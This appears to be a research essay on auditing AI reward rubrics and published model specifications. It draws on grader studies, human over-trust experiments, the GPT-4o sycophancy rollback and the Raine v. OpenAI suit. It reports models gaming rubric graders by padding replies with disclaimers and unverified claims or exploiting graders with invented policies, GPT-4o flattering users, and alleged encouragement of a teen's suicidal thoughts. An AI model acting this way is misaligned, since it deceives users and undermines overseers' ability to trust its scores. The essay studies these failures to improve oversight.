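The rubrics' weights probably explain this. The team classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded replies for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding something, including 3.6% for avoiding factual errors. Although rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, they can't anticipate every way an answer might be false or padded.

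During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria, by weight, to meeting 42.5%, which added about 13 points out of 100 to its average score. A reply that failed every criterion on factual errors would lose only 3.6 points on average, so a model can gain a lot by adding material even if some of it is wrong. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, perhaps because a model can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

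Replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims, but the number of inclusion criteria a reply met was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were false. The longer replies seem to have more errors mainly because they contain more claims. The team did not train a model on rubrics with different weights, so the evidence for this is only correlational.

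The judges without a rubric also had written instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. A different prompt might have produced a smaller preference for the original model than 78.4%. Still, accuracy is a reasonable priority for medical advice, and the rubrics gave it very little weight.

The preference was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. In HealthBench's own rubrics, 22.5% of the weight is on things to avoid. But the model had trained on the original rubrics, so this result can't show whether training on more balanced rubrics would have prevented the decline.

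### Telling the two failures apart

An auditor needs to know whether the grader failed to enforce the rubric or enforced an incomplete one, because the two problems have different signs and remedies.

| | Text not enforced | Text enforced but incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The rubric requires three symptoms, and the grader accepts two | The rubric rewards every added fact and barely penalizes false ones |
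| Can an auditor find it by reading the rubric? | No | Often, by looking for missing criteria and low weights |
| Useful test | Re-score replies with better graders and the same rubric | Ask experts to compare replies without the rubric |
| Remedy | A better grader | A better rubric |

The most obvious improvement on reading the rubric is to re-score replies with better graders. Re-scoring can reveal poor enforcement, but it can give false assurance if the rubric is incomplete. An auditor who had checked the strong medical run with the reference panel and the developer's rubrics would have found that training improved replies on 85.8% of prompts. Because of the rubric text itself, the auditor would have missed the decline in accuracy and relevance. But an auditor who read the rubrics' weights could have noticed that avoiding errors counted for little, so the readable text would have helped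 here.

Both failures can occur in the same run. GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical model fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. The strong grader removed more than half of the decline in each domain, and incomplete rubrics probably explain much of the rest.

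An outsider who has only the finished model may not be able to tell why it fails some criteria. At step 450 of the weak medical run, the panel gave the model about 36% of the available reward. That score alone doesn't show whether the training grader had wrongly credited the unmet criteria or the model had never learned to meet them. The training grader's verdicts would show which had happened.

### Stronger graders

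Replacing the grader is the most direct remedy for poor enforcement, and it clearly helped Mahmoud and colleagues. But a developer can't choose a grader just by how well it agrees with a reference grader. After Liu and colleagues trained their graders, those that reasoned before scoring agreed with the reference, GPT-OSS-120B, only slightly more than those that didn't. When the graders were then used to train models, the results differed much more. Models trained against graders without reasoning soon began to receive lower scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Those trained against graders with reasoning received high scores, but did so by using tricks such as the invented policies. Giving the graders without reasoning detailed rubrics did not solve the problem.

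Using a trusted grader occasionally may not be enough either. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, consulting a correct checker every 10 steps made plateaus temporary instead of permanent, but preventing collapse required consulting it every 2 steps. Even then, the model kept producing the text that triggered the flawed checker.

### Changing which criteria count

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a cheap grader harder to exploit. At each training step, they randomly removed some of each prompt's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, and calculated the reward from the rest. They scored all replies to the same prompt on the same criteria, so the rewards remained comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only on the steps that include that criterion, while a reply that is good in many ways scores well on almost any selection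 of criteria.

A Scale AI study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, as the reference grader. Without dropout, the largest medical model's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training grader rose to 72%. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' finding with a different model and different test prompts. It is not fully independent evidence, because both studies come from Scale AI and use the same rubric collection and weak grader.

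The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and overclaimed criteria are those that only the training grader accepted.

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Late reference score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
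| Overclaimed criteria | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. The science result is fairly convincing, since dropout helped at all three model sizes and both removal rates. The medical gains are less certain. The largest was for the model with 4 billion parameters, whose late score rose 3.0 points, from 23.2% to 26.2%. When the team repeated that dropout run, the model scored 23.1%, so the entire gain could have been chance.

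Randomly removing criteria is less effective when a rubric states the same requirement several times, as rubrics often do. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing whole groups of similar criteria, which gave somewhat better results. Increasing the weight of the criteria that best distinguished between replies produced worse results than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the model was learning to exploit those criteria.

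Dropout doesn't correct the grader's mistakes, and about 30% to 37% of criteria were still overclaimed in the table above. It also can't add a missing criterion. Because each step uses only part of the rubric, an auditor should read the published text as a description of the average reward.

### Repairing the rubric

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe RubricArmor, a method for finding omissions in a rubric before training. One language model tries to write a bad reply that meets every criterion. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad reply now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

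In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the reply names Paris. A reply that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric adds a check for that error. Writing flawed replies like this one made the repaired rubrics more accurate. With the full method, they picked the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, compared with 71.7% when the system only described possible defects and 74.0% for the best competing method.

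Repaired rubrics also produced the best trained model in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. But GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, and it had rewarded invented usage policies as the judge in Liu and colleagues' study. The team didn't track reward hacking during training, so the evidence that repair reduces it is indirect. If the judge that confirms defects makes a mistake, it can also put a bad criterion into the rubric.

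Outside auditors could use the attack on any published rubric. They would need only the rubric's text and a grader of their own to look for bad replies that meet every criterion. Finding such replies would show that the rubric allows them, but not that the developer's model had learned to write them.

Fixing a rubric before training can miss problems that appear only as the model changes. *CARE* (2026) therefore proposes updating rubrics during training when the model starts to exploit loopholes or shows bad behavior that no criterion covers. A single published rubric would then describe the reward for only part of the run, so an auditor would need every version and the dates each was in use.

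## Whether readable criteria make auditors less careful

A grader that departs from its rubric misleads people who trust the rubric, but not auditors who read it only as a statement of intent. The case against readable criteria therefore depends partly on whether reading them makes auditors more confident than the text justifies, and whether confident auditors then check less. Researchers have studied similar questions in experiments using apartment prices, bail decisions and company accounts. The results support the claim about confidence fairly well, but the evidence on checking is thinner and more mixed.

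### Trusting a list of rules

The experiment in *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) closely resembles reading a rubric. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, and generated three sets of if-then rules that imitated its decisions.

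Next, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown | Mention race and gender? | Mention jail terms and missed court dates? | Match with the model's decisions | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
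| Imitation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Rules that leave out race can imitate a model that uses it because other facts, such as zip code, often correlate with race. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance. The students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

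The students did read the rules critically, since nearly all rejected the model when the rules mentioned race. But most did not doubt that the rules described how the model worked, and none had a way to check. When six other students could question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it. Six people is a small sample, but the result suggests that letting people probe a model protects them better than warning them does.

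An auditor who reads a rubric and finds no objectionable criteria is in a similar position to the students who saw the last imitation. The 98.2% match is also far higher than the roughly 76% that Sodhi and colleagues achieved when they recovered rubrics from a learned reward model. Even a very accurate description of a reward could omit what an auditor most needs to know.

### Missing a mistake in plain view

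People can also overlook a model's mistake when they can see its true formula. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and, for those compared below, the same predictions. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw the formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

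This formula badly overprices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the $350,000 figure lowered their own estimates less than people who couldn't, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on how much people corrected the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 less |
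| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable effect |
| 4, without an alert | About 400 | Two apartments with three bathrooms | 0.35 and 0.37 less |
| 4, with an alert | About 400 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No detectable effect |

The effects are in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report. An effect of 0.35 is modest. If you randomly picked one person from each group, the one who couldn't see the formula would make the larger correction about 60% of the time.

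Greater trust probably doesn't explain this. On ordinary apartments, people followed a simple visible formula no more closely than a complicated hidden one. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the visible formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but in the second they did not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. An auditor working through the 89 active criteria in Gaebler and colleagues' rubric could miss a strange reply for the same reason, without trusting the developer any more.

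The formula did help the researchers, however. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the formula and seeing that it put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and they note that such analysis would have been harder with a hidden model. While the participants were pricing apartments, the researchers were looking for a case where the model would fail, which is what auditors are also doing, or should be doing.

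### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Explanations of single decisions affect people differently, because each one supports the answer the AI has just given. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. Each condition had about 100 people.

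Explanations did not make people more accurate overall. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when shown only the AI's confidence and 88% with a standard explanation, a difference well within chance. But explanations tended to help people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

Book reviews were an exception, where a standard explanation improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, so they may have seen it make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. An auditor who has seen a grader make a few obvious errors may likewise be harder to reassure.

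People's opinions of the AI's help were a poor guide to its value. Among those judging beer reviews, 70% called the AI useful when it came with human-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, even though the explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

### Experts with tools they half understood

The participants in that study and in the apartment experiments were mostly laypeople, but expertise in machine learning protects only partly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes and a widely used tool that shows what influenced its predictions. They had built in six common problems. For instance, they had changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

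On average, the data scientists identified 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed anything wrong with the ages, and one participant concluded that the jump at 38 "makes sense". Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Nobody did the task without a tool, so the study can't show that the charts made them worse at finding problems. It does show that even people who build such models for a living can be confident in their understanding and still miss many of the problems.

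A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists tested whether the content of the charts mattered. Some participants saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important factors look the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did. Many cited their general experience or performance figures to explain their ratings. More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the scrambled charts.

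Kaur et al. (2024) later cited several studies in which practitioners and ordinary users over-trusted such tools. Most of this evidence predates daily chatbot use, and people's habits may have changed since.

### Financial auditors and checklists

Accounting researchers have spent decades testing how professional auditors respond to written lists. In an experiment that Wood describes in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Pincus (1989) gave some auditors a questionnaire about possible signs of fraud. The questionnaire made no significant difference when the company in the case was honest, but when the company was fraudulent, auditors who had it rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't. Pincus suggested that auditors without the questionnaire may have concentrated on bad signs, while the questionnaire led others to weigh good and neutral signs too.

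A second experiment, based on a fraud that had led to action by US regulators, had a similar result. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, had 69 auditors assess the risk of fraud and plan the audit. Those given a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those without one. Those given a standard audit program, a ready-made list of procedures, designed plans less effective at finding the fraud and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists.

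The second result is some of the better evidence on checking because it concerns the work auditors planned, not just their opinions. The link from confidence to checking was less clear, since auditors who saw a higher risk were more willing to consult specialists but did not plan better procedures themselves. The ready-made program could have weakened the plans simply by giving auditors something to copy.

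Part of the explanation may be dilution, the psychologists' term for irrelevant facts weakening people's response to relevant ones. Wood asked 140 auditors, averaging about three years' experience, to assess fraud risk at an invented textbook publisher. Irrelevant facts lowered their risk ratings, and did so more when the auditors used a list of warning signs. Wood's explanation is that the list encourages auditors to compare a company with a picture of a typical fraud, so any fact that doesn't fit the picture seems reassuring, even the company's choice of paid holidays. In an AI audit, many satisfied criteria about tone and formatting might weaken an auditor's response to one serious failure in the same way.

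Breaking a judgment into parts can also make people easier to reassure. Wilks and Zimbelman (2004), in *Decomposition of fraud risk assessments and auditors' sensitivity to fraud cues*, ran an experiment with 52 audit managers. Compared with managers who made one overall judgment, those who assessed the components of fraud risk separately responded more strongly to evidence about opportunities and incentives for fraud, but apparently only when that evidence suggested a low risk. Rubrics also break judgments into parts, so if AI auditors respond to them in the same way, a criterion that looks well satisfied will reassure them more than a badly failed one will worry them.

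*Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) tests the checklist most like a published rubric. In the experiment, 55 experienced auditors at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands judged accounting methods that flattered a company's results without openly breaking the rules. Half first completed a checklist confirming that the accounts contained every required disclosure. The accounts did contain them, but that had no bearing on whether the methods were appropriate. Yet the auditors who completed the checklist judged the methods more leniently. Confirming that each passage of a behavior specification has a matching rubric item is the same sort of exercise, and it likewise provides no information about the grader.

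The effect was stronger when the company's management had hired the auditors than when an independent audit committee had. Auditors hired by an AI developer may be similarly inclined to accept a favorable reading.

Written aids can also improve auditors' work, and Van Rinsum and colleagues list several studies in which they did. In one, a questionnaire helped auditors find more weaknesses in a company's internal controls. In another, more auditors insisted on writing down obsolete stock against the client's wishes when an aid made them consider the harm a favorable opinion could cause. The aids that worked gave auditors things to look for or made them consider what could go wrong. A rubric could do the first well, but it offers little help with the second, because developers write it to describe good replies.

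### Whether reassurance replaces checking

Most of these experiments measured judgments, but the claim that readable criteria displace deeper checks, which draws on Power's account of auditing, needs evidence about what auditors do next. *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism* comes closer to providing that evidence. Professional auditors who started with a low assessment of fraud risk were less skeptical during the later detailed work than auditors who had received no assessment.

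That response may have been sensible, since auditors should spend their time elsewhere if a low-risk assessment is accurate. Checking less becomes harmful when the assessment rests on little evidence. In the earlier invented example, publication raised the probability of compliance by only four points, which would justify almost no reduction in checking.

Skepticism is also different from the number or quality of checks an auditor runs. Asare and Wright's ready-made audit programs did lead to worse plans, but a list of procedures sets out how auditors should do their work, whereas reward criteria describe what the developer wanted from the model. An auditor could turn the criteria into hundreds of test prompts, as Ahmed and colleagues did with published specifications. The accounting experiments don't rule out that readable criteria would lead AI auditors to check more.

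### How far the findings carry over

The results from professional auditors are the most relevant in one respect, because the auditors were doing the work they are paid for. Laypeople have less reason to be careful with an online task that pays a few dollars and carries no risk of a lawsuit. But law students, data scientists and Big Four auditors all showed some form of the problem, so training alone probably won't prevent it. Seniority may help. In an earlier study that Wood cites, irrelevant facts affected the judgments of less experienced auditors but not those of partners and experienced managers.

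What people read matters as much as who they are. Bansal and colleagues' explanations each supported one answer, but a rubric applies to every reply and doesn't argue that any particular reply is good. Their finding about wrong advice would apply better to an auditor reading a grader's written reasons for a verdict. Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules are a better comparison because they covered a whole model. An important difference is that their students were told to expect a description of the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic warn readers that their specifications describe intended behavior. Readers may not remember that warning, though, since a warning did little to help the students.

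Fraud is also an imperfect comparison. A fraudulent company hides evidence from its auditors, while a developer may not know that its grader has been crediting partial answers. Fraud checklists also contain warning signs, so a company that shows few of them is somewhat less suspicious. The disclosure checklist is a better match for a rubric because both list things that should be present.

These experiments make it likely that some auditors would trust a readable rubric too much, but they don't show by how much. The measurable effects in the apartment experiments were modest, and the large effect in the bail experiment came from rules that the researchers had designed to mislead.

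### Telling auditors to test the text

Defenders of publication can reply that firms could train auditors to treat every criterion as a claim by the developer and to give no credit for it until they had tested it. Financial auditors already learn to treat management's statements this way.

A general instruction may not be enough. In the bail experiment, most students who saw rules without race or gender still trusted the model despite a clear warning. More specific interventions did better. In the apartment experiments, the message about an unusual layout removed the harm from a visible formula, but writing it required knowing which apartments were unusual. Visible formulas also did no detectable harm when people made their own estimates first, which requires no advance knowledge of the model's faults.

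Prompts about motives can help too. *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, an accounting dissertation, reports that auditors identified more fraud risks when a prompt made them connect warning signs with what the client's managers were trying to achieve. In another dissertation, *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Fraud Specialist and Audit Mindsets* (Chui, 2010), 85 accounting students assessed fraud risk better after adopting the mindset of a fraud specialist. Students may respond to this coaching more readily than auditors with settled habits.

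An AI audit could borrow these methods. One member of the team could use the rubric to write test prompts, while colleagues who hadn't seen it judged the replies and recorded how often the model misbehaved. They would compare their figures with the developer's claims only after recording them. The team could also ask how a model might earn a high reward for a bad reply, which is the question RubricArmor puts to a language model. This would keep the main benefit of a readable rubric, which is that it suggests what to test, and make the rubric less likely to bias the results.

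### A direct test

None of the experiments above asked auditors to judge a language model with and without its reward criteria. Such a test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would train a model with a written rubric and choose 20 claims about its replies, such as "fewer than 5% of refusals are judgmental". They would use a large sample of human-labeled replies to establish which claims were true. The false claims should include some about behavior that the rubric addresses but the grader enforced badly.

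Every auditor would receive the 20 claims and the same small sample of replies. The researchers would randomly assign auditors to see the rubric alone, the rubric with the grader's error rate on each criterion, or no rubric. Without the claims, auditors who saw no rubric would have no standard to apply, and the researchers could not separate the benefit of having a standard from the effect of believing that training enforced it. The error rates should come from late in training, since a grader that looks accurate at the start can become much less accurate.

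Each auditor would state a probability p that each claim is true. With t equal to 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the researchers would score the answer as

(p − t)²

where lower is better. An auditor who is 90% sure of a false claim scores 0.81, and one who is 60% sure scores 0.36. Average confidence would reveal false assurance directly. If 12 of the 20 claims are true, it should be about 60% in every group. Suppose it is 80% among auditors who saw only the rubric and 65% among those who saw neither document. The rubric has then added 15 points of unjustified confidence. If the group with error rates averages 62%, the remedy is to publish the error rates, and withholding the rubric would be a mistake.

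To test whether confidence makes auditors check less, the researchers could give them a fixed budget to spend on more replies, a second grader or an expert's opinion, and let them keep part of what they didn't spend. Auditors with the rubric might spend less and miss more false claims. They might also spend the same amount on better-chosen checks and catch more false claims, which would mean the rubric was making them more careful. A fourth group could receive the rubric with instructions to treat it as an untested claim.

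The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. A study with one measurement per person needs about 130 people in each group, or nearly 400 for the first three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations. Wood's experiment, the largest of the accounting studies described here, had 140 participants. Averaging each auditor's answers over 20 claims would reduce the noise, so a smaller study might be enough.

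## How published criteria have been used in disputes and in publicity

People have cited published criteria in discussions of a failed product update, in lawsuits and in arguments about whether AI companies deserve trust. Most of these cases involve OpenAI. Both OpenAI and its critics have used its Model Spec to identify faults after they occurred, but there is little sign that it has prevented such faults.

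### What counts as safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting something as evidence of safety when it does little to make a system safer. It doesn't require a lie, since a developer can sincerely overrate its own document. To tell whether a published text constrains a developer or mainly improves its image, look at how the developer uses it:

| Test | Suggests a real constraint | Suggests safety-washing |
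|---|---|---|
| Does the text commit the developer to anything checkable? | A rule that outsiders can test by sampling replies | A rule that almost any reply satisfies |
| Does the developer report failures against it? | It publishes breach rates, including bad ones | It cites the text only to praise its models |
| Does the text replace costlier evidence? | Test results come with it | The developer offers the text when people ask for test results |

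The same document can score well on one test and badly on another, and its score can change over time. The tests also don't prove that the text caused anything. Proving that would require a case in which a developer accepted a setback, such as a delayed launch, that it would have avoided had it not published the rule. Companies mostly make such decisions in private, so the texts may constrain them more than outsiders can see.

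Test results can also be used for safety-washing. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely scores on AI safety benchmarks track general capabilities across dozens of models. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with both capabilities and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety score as a safety advance. Ren and colleagues want the field to define safety research goals so that progress on them is measurably separate from progress in general capabilities.

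Suppose scores for following a specification correlated with capability at 0.9. Capability alone would then predict 81% (0.9²) of the variation in scores between models. Safety work might still explain part of that 81%, because developers of capable models may also spend more on safety, but we couldn't tell how much from the scores. Newer Claude models comply better with Anthropic's constitution, and it is similarly unclear how much of that improvement came from safety work, though users benefit either way.

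Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, are more worried about who does the checking. They argue that transparency alone doesn't address risk, that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", and that standards written by the industry lack credibility. They also say that fixed standards go out of date, and that one that suited ChatGPT in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023 because OpenAI had changed the underlying models and the ways people could use them. They propose an independent board that would keep revising the standards for AI audits, as comparable bodies do in accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals.

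The board would have auditors examine a developer's process as well as its finished model. This is sensible because some faults in training leave no visible trace in the model. But Power complained that auditors check an organization's control systems instead of its work, and a process audit could easily do the same. Manheim and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with other industries, and they acknowledge that companies have captured regulators in some of them. The value of a process audit depends on what the auditors test themselves. They would learn more by putting a bad model through a developer's review procedure, to see whether it blocks the launch, than by confirming that the procedure exists.

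### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that broke the company's published rule against sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The model was part of a product that 500 million people used each week. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version of the Spec, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among that version's rules. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes wording from the same version that allowed the assistant to "politely push back" against some requests. OpenAI published another version of the *Model Spec* on April 11, 2025, two weeks before this release.

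On April 24 and 25, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

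Changes that are harmless individually can add up. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.12 in favor of flattery. The frank reply still wins by 0.08 after either change alone, but the flattering reply wins by 0.04 after both. A team that tests the changes one at a time will approve both, so flattery can come out ahead without anyone editing the Spec.

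An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described user feedback as one way the company taught its models to apply the Spec's principles. So OpenAI thought thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped its models follow the Spec, but they probably made the model less likely to follow it. An outsider who knew that agreement with the Spec was one of the rewards would still have needed to know how heavily each reward counted to predict this.

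The update then passed OpenAI's checks before launch:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behavior | Generally good | None that decided launches tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No reported obstacle | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | Liking a model is compatible with being flattered by it |
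| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behavior was "slightly off" | OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |

The expert testers knew the Model Spec thoroughly, and OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

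The Spec played a larger part afterwards. OpenAI described the behavior as something the Spec "explicitly discourages", and outside critics quoted that admission and asked for tests of every goal in the document. The company conceded that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioral problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to measure adherence to the Spec better. Its first post had also promised more guardrails for honesty and transparency, which it cited as principles in the Spec. The results Guo and Wolfe published in 2026 partly fulfilled the promise to improve measurement.

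Anyone who distrusts readable criteria can cite this case. The rule was public and clear, yet training rewarded the opposite. People who knew the text well and could use the model still approved it, so an auditor with only the text could not have caught the problem. By the tests above, OpenAI had a checkable rule in April 2025 but no results to report on whether the model followed it.

Defenders of publication can also cite this case. OpenAI's own document ruled out this kind of warmth, so the company couldn't pretend that it had wanted a warmer personality. It reported the failure in detail, and the written rule gave it something definite to test in future.

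The skeptics are more convincing about prevention. It is hard to know how much the Spec contributed to the correction, because people can recognize gross flattery without a specification, and OpenAI might have withdrawn the update just as quickly if it had never published one. The Spec's influence on the repair is easier to see, since OpenAI promised to test adherence to it.

The case is weaker evidence that the text itself gave false assurance. OpenAI says that good test results and users' approval persuaded it to launch, and its account doesn't mention anyone being reassured by the Spec. The misplaced confidence came from measurements that left out the relevant behavior. Manheim and colleagues' point about fixed standards also applies. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, and it hadn't announced this one in advance because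 it expected the effect to be subtle. An audit from the previous summer would therefore have been of little use by April.

### Versions of the Model Spec in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family. The family's lawyers at Edelson PC base much of their argument in the *First Amended Complaint* on changes in OpenAI's published rules.

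| Version | Wording that the lawyers quote | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule five days before launching GPT-4o, to keep users engaged |
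| Model Spec, February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm" | OpenAI weakened its protections again by leaving suicide off the list of disallowed content |

OpenAI had presented the February 2025 version very differently. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the revision as reinforcing the company's commitments to customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm. Both versions are public, so anyone can compare them and judge the two descriptions.

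The comparison doesn't entirely favor the family. The 2022 wording covers requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. A teenager who confides suicidal feelings isn't necessarily making such a request, so that wording may never have required ChatGPT to refuse all discussion of suicide. The later versions also prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. And there is a reasonable case for replacing a flat refusal with a sympathetic reply, as OpenAI did in its experiments with soft refusals.

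The lawyers have better evidence for their claim that the rules conflicted. They allege that the Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users had good intentions and not ask them to clarify. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* found a similar conflict in OpenAI's Spec. That finding supports the lawyers' criticism of the Spec, but not their allegation that the conflict contributed to a death.

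Edelson PC connects the text to the death by treating the Spec as if it were ChatGPT's program. The lawyers write that it "provides the motivations that underlie every action ChatGPT takes" and allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after the February "reprogramming". But publishing a new Spec doesn't retrain a model, and OpenAI's training lags behind revisions, so the version of GPT-4o that Adam used in March may have reflected the February text, the previous one or, on some points, neither. The lawyers would need training records to settle this, and a court can order a company to hand over records that an ordinary auditor never sees.

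The published versions are better evidence of what OpenAI decided than of what it rewarded, and its decisions matter to the lawsuit. According to TIME, the family's lawyers say the amended complaint changes their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. One of them, Jay Edelson, told TIME that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement". The dated public texts gave that allegation much more support than it would otherwise have had so early in the case.

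The complaint also makes an allegation about testing that is closer to false assurance. Citing OpenAI's report on the later GPT-5 model, the lawyers say that GPT-4o scored 100% on instructions for self-harm in single-question tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. They also quote OpenAI's acknowledgment in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. If the figures mean what the lawyers say, anyone who took the perfect score as evidence about long conversations would have been badly misled, though by a test score rather than a written rule.

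OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its answer to the lawsuit attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product and pointed to terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide, TechSpot reports. The company also says that ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats. Edelson replied that the company had ignored the evidence that it twice changed the Spec. Both sides rely on rules that OpenAI wrote, the family on those for the model and the company on those for users.

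In February 2026, a judge granted a request to coordinate the Raines' case with eleven others and paused all twelve until a new judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. By December 1, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The claims about the Model Spec remain allegations.

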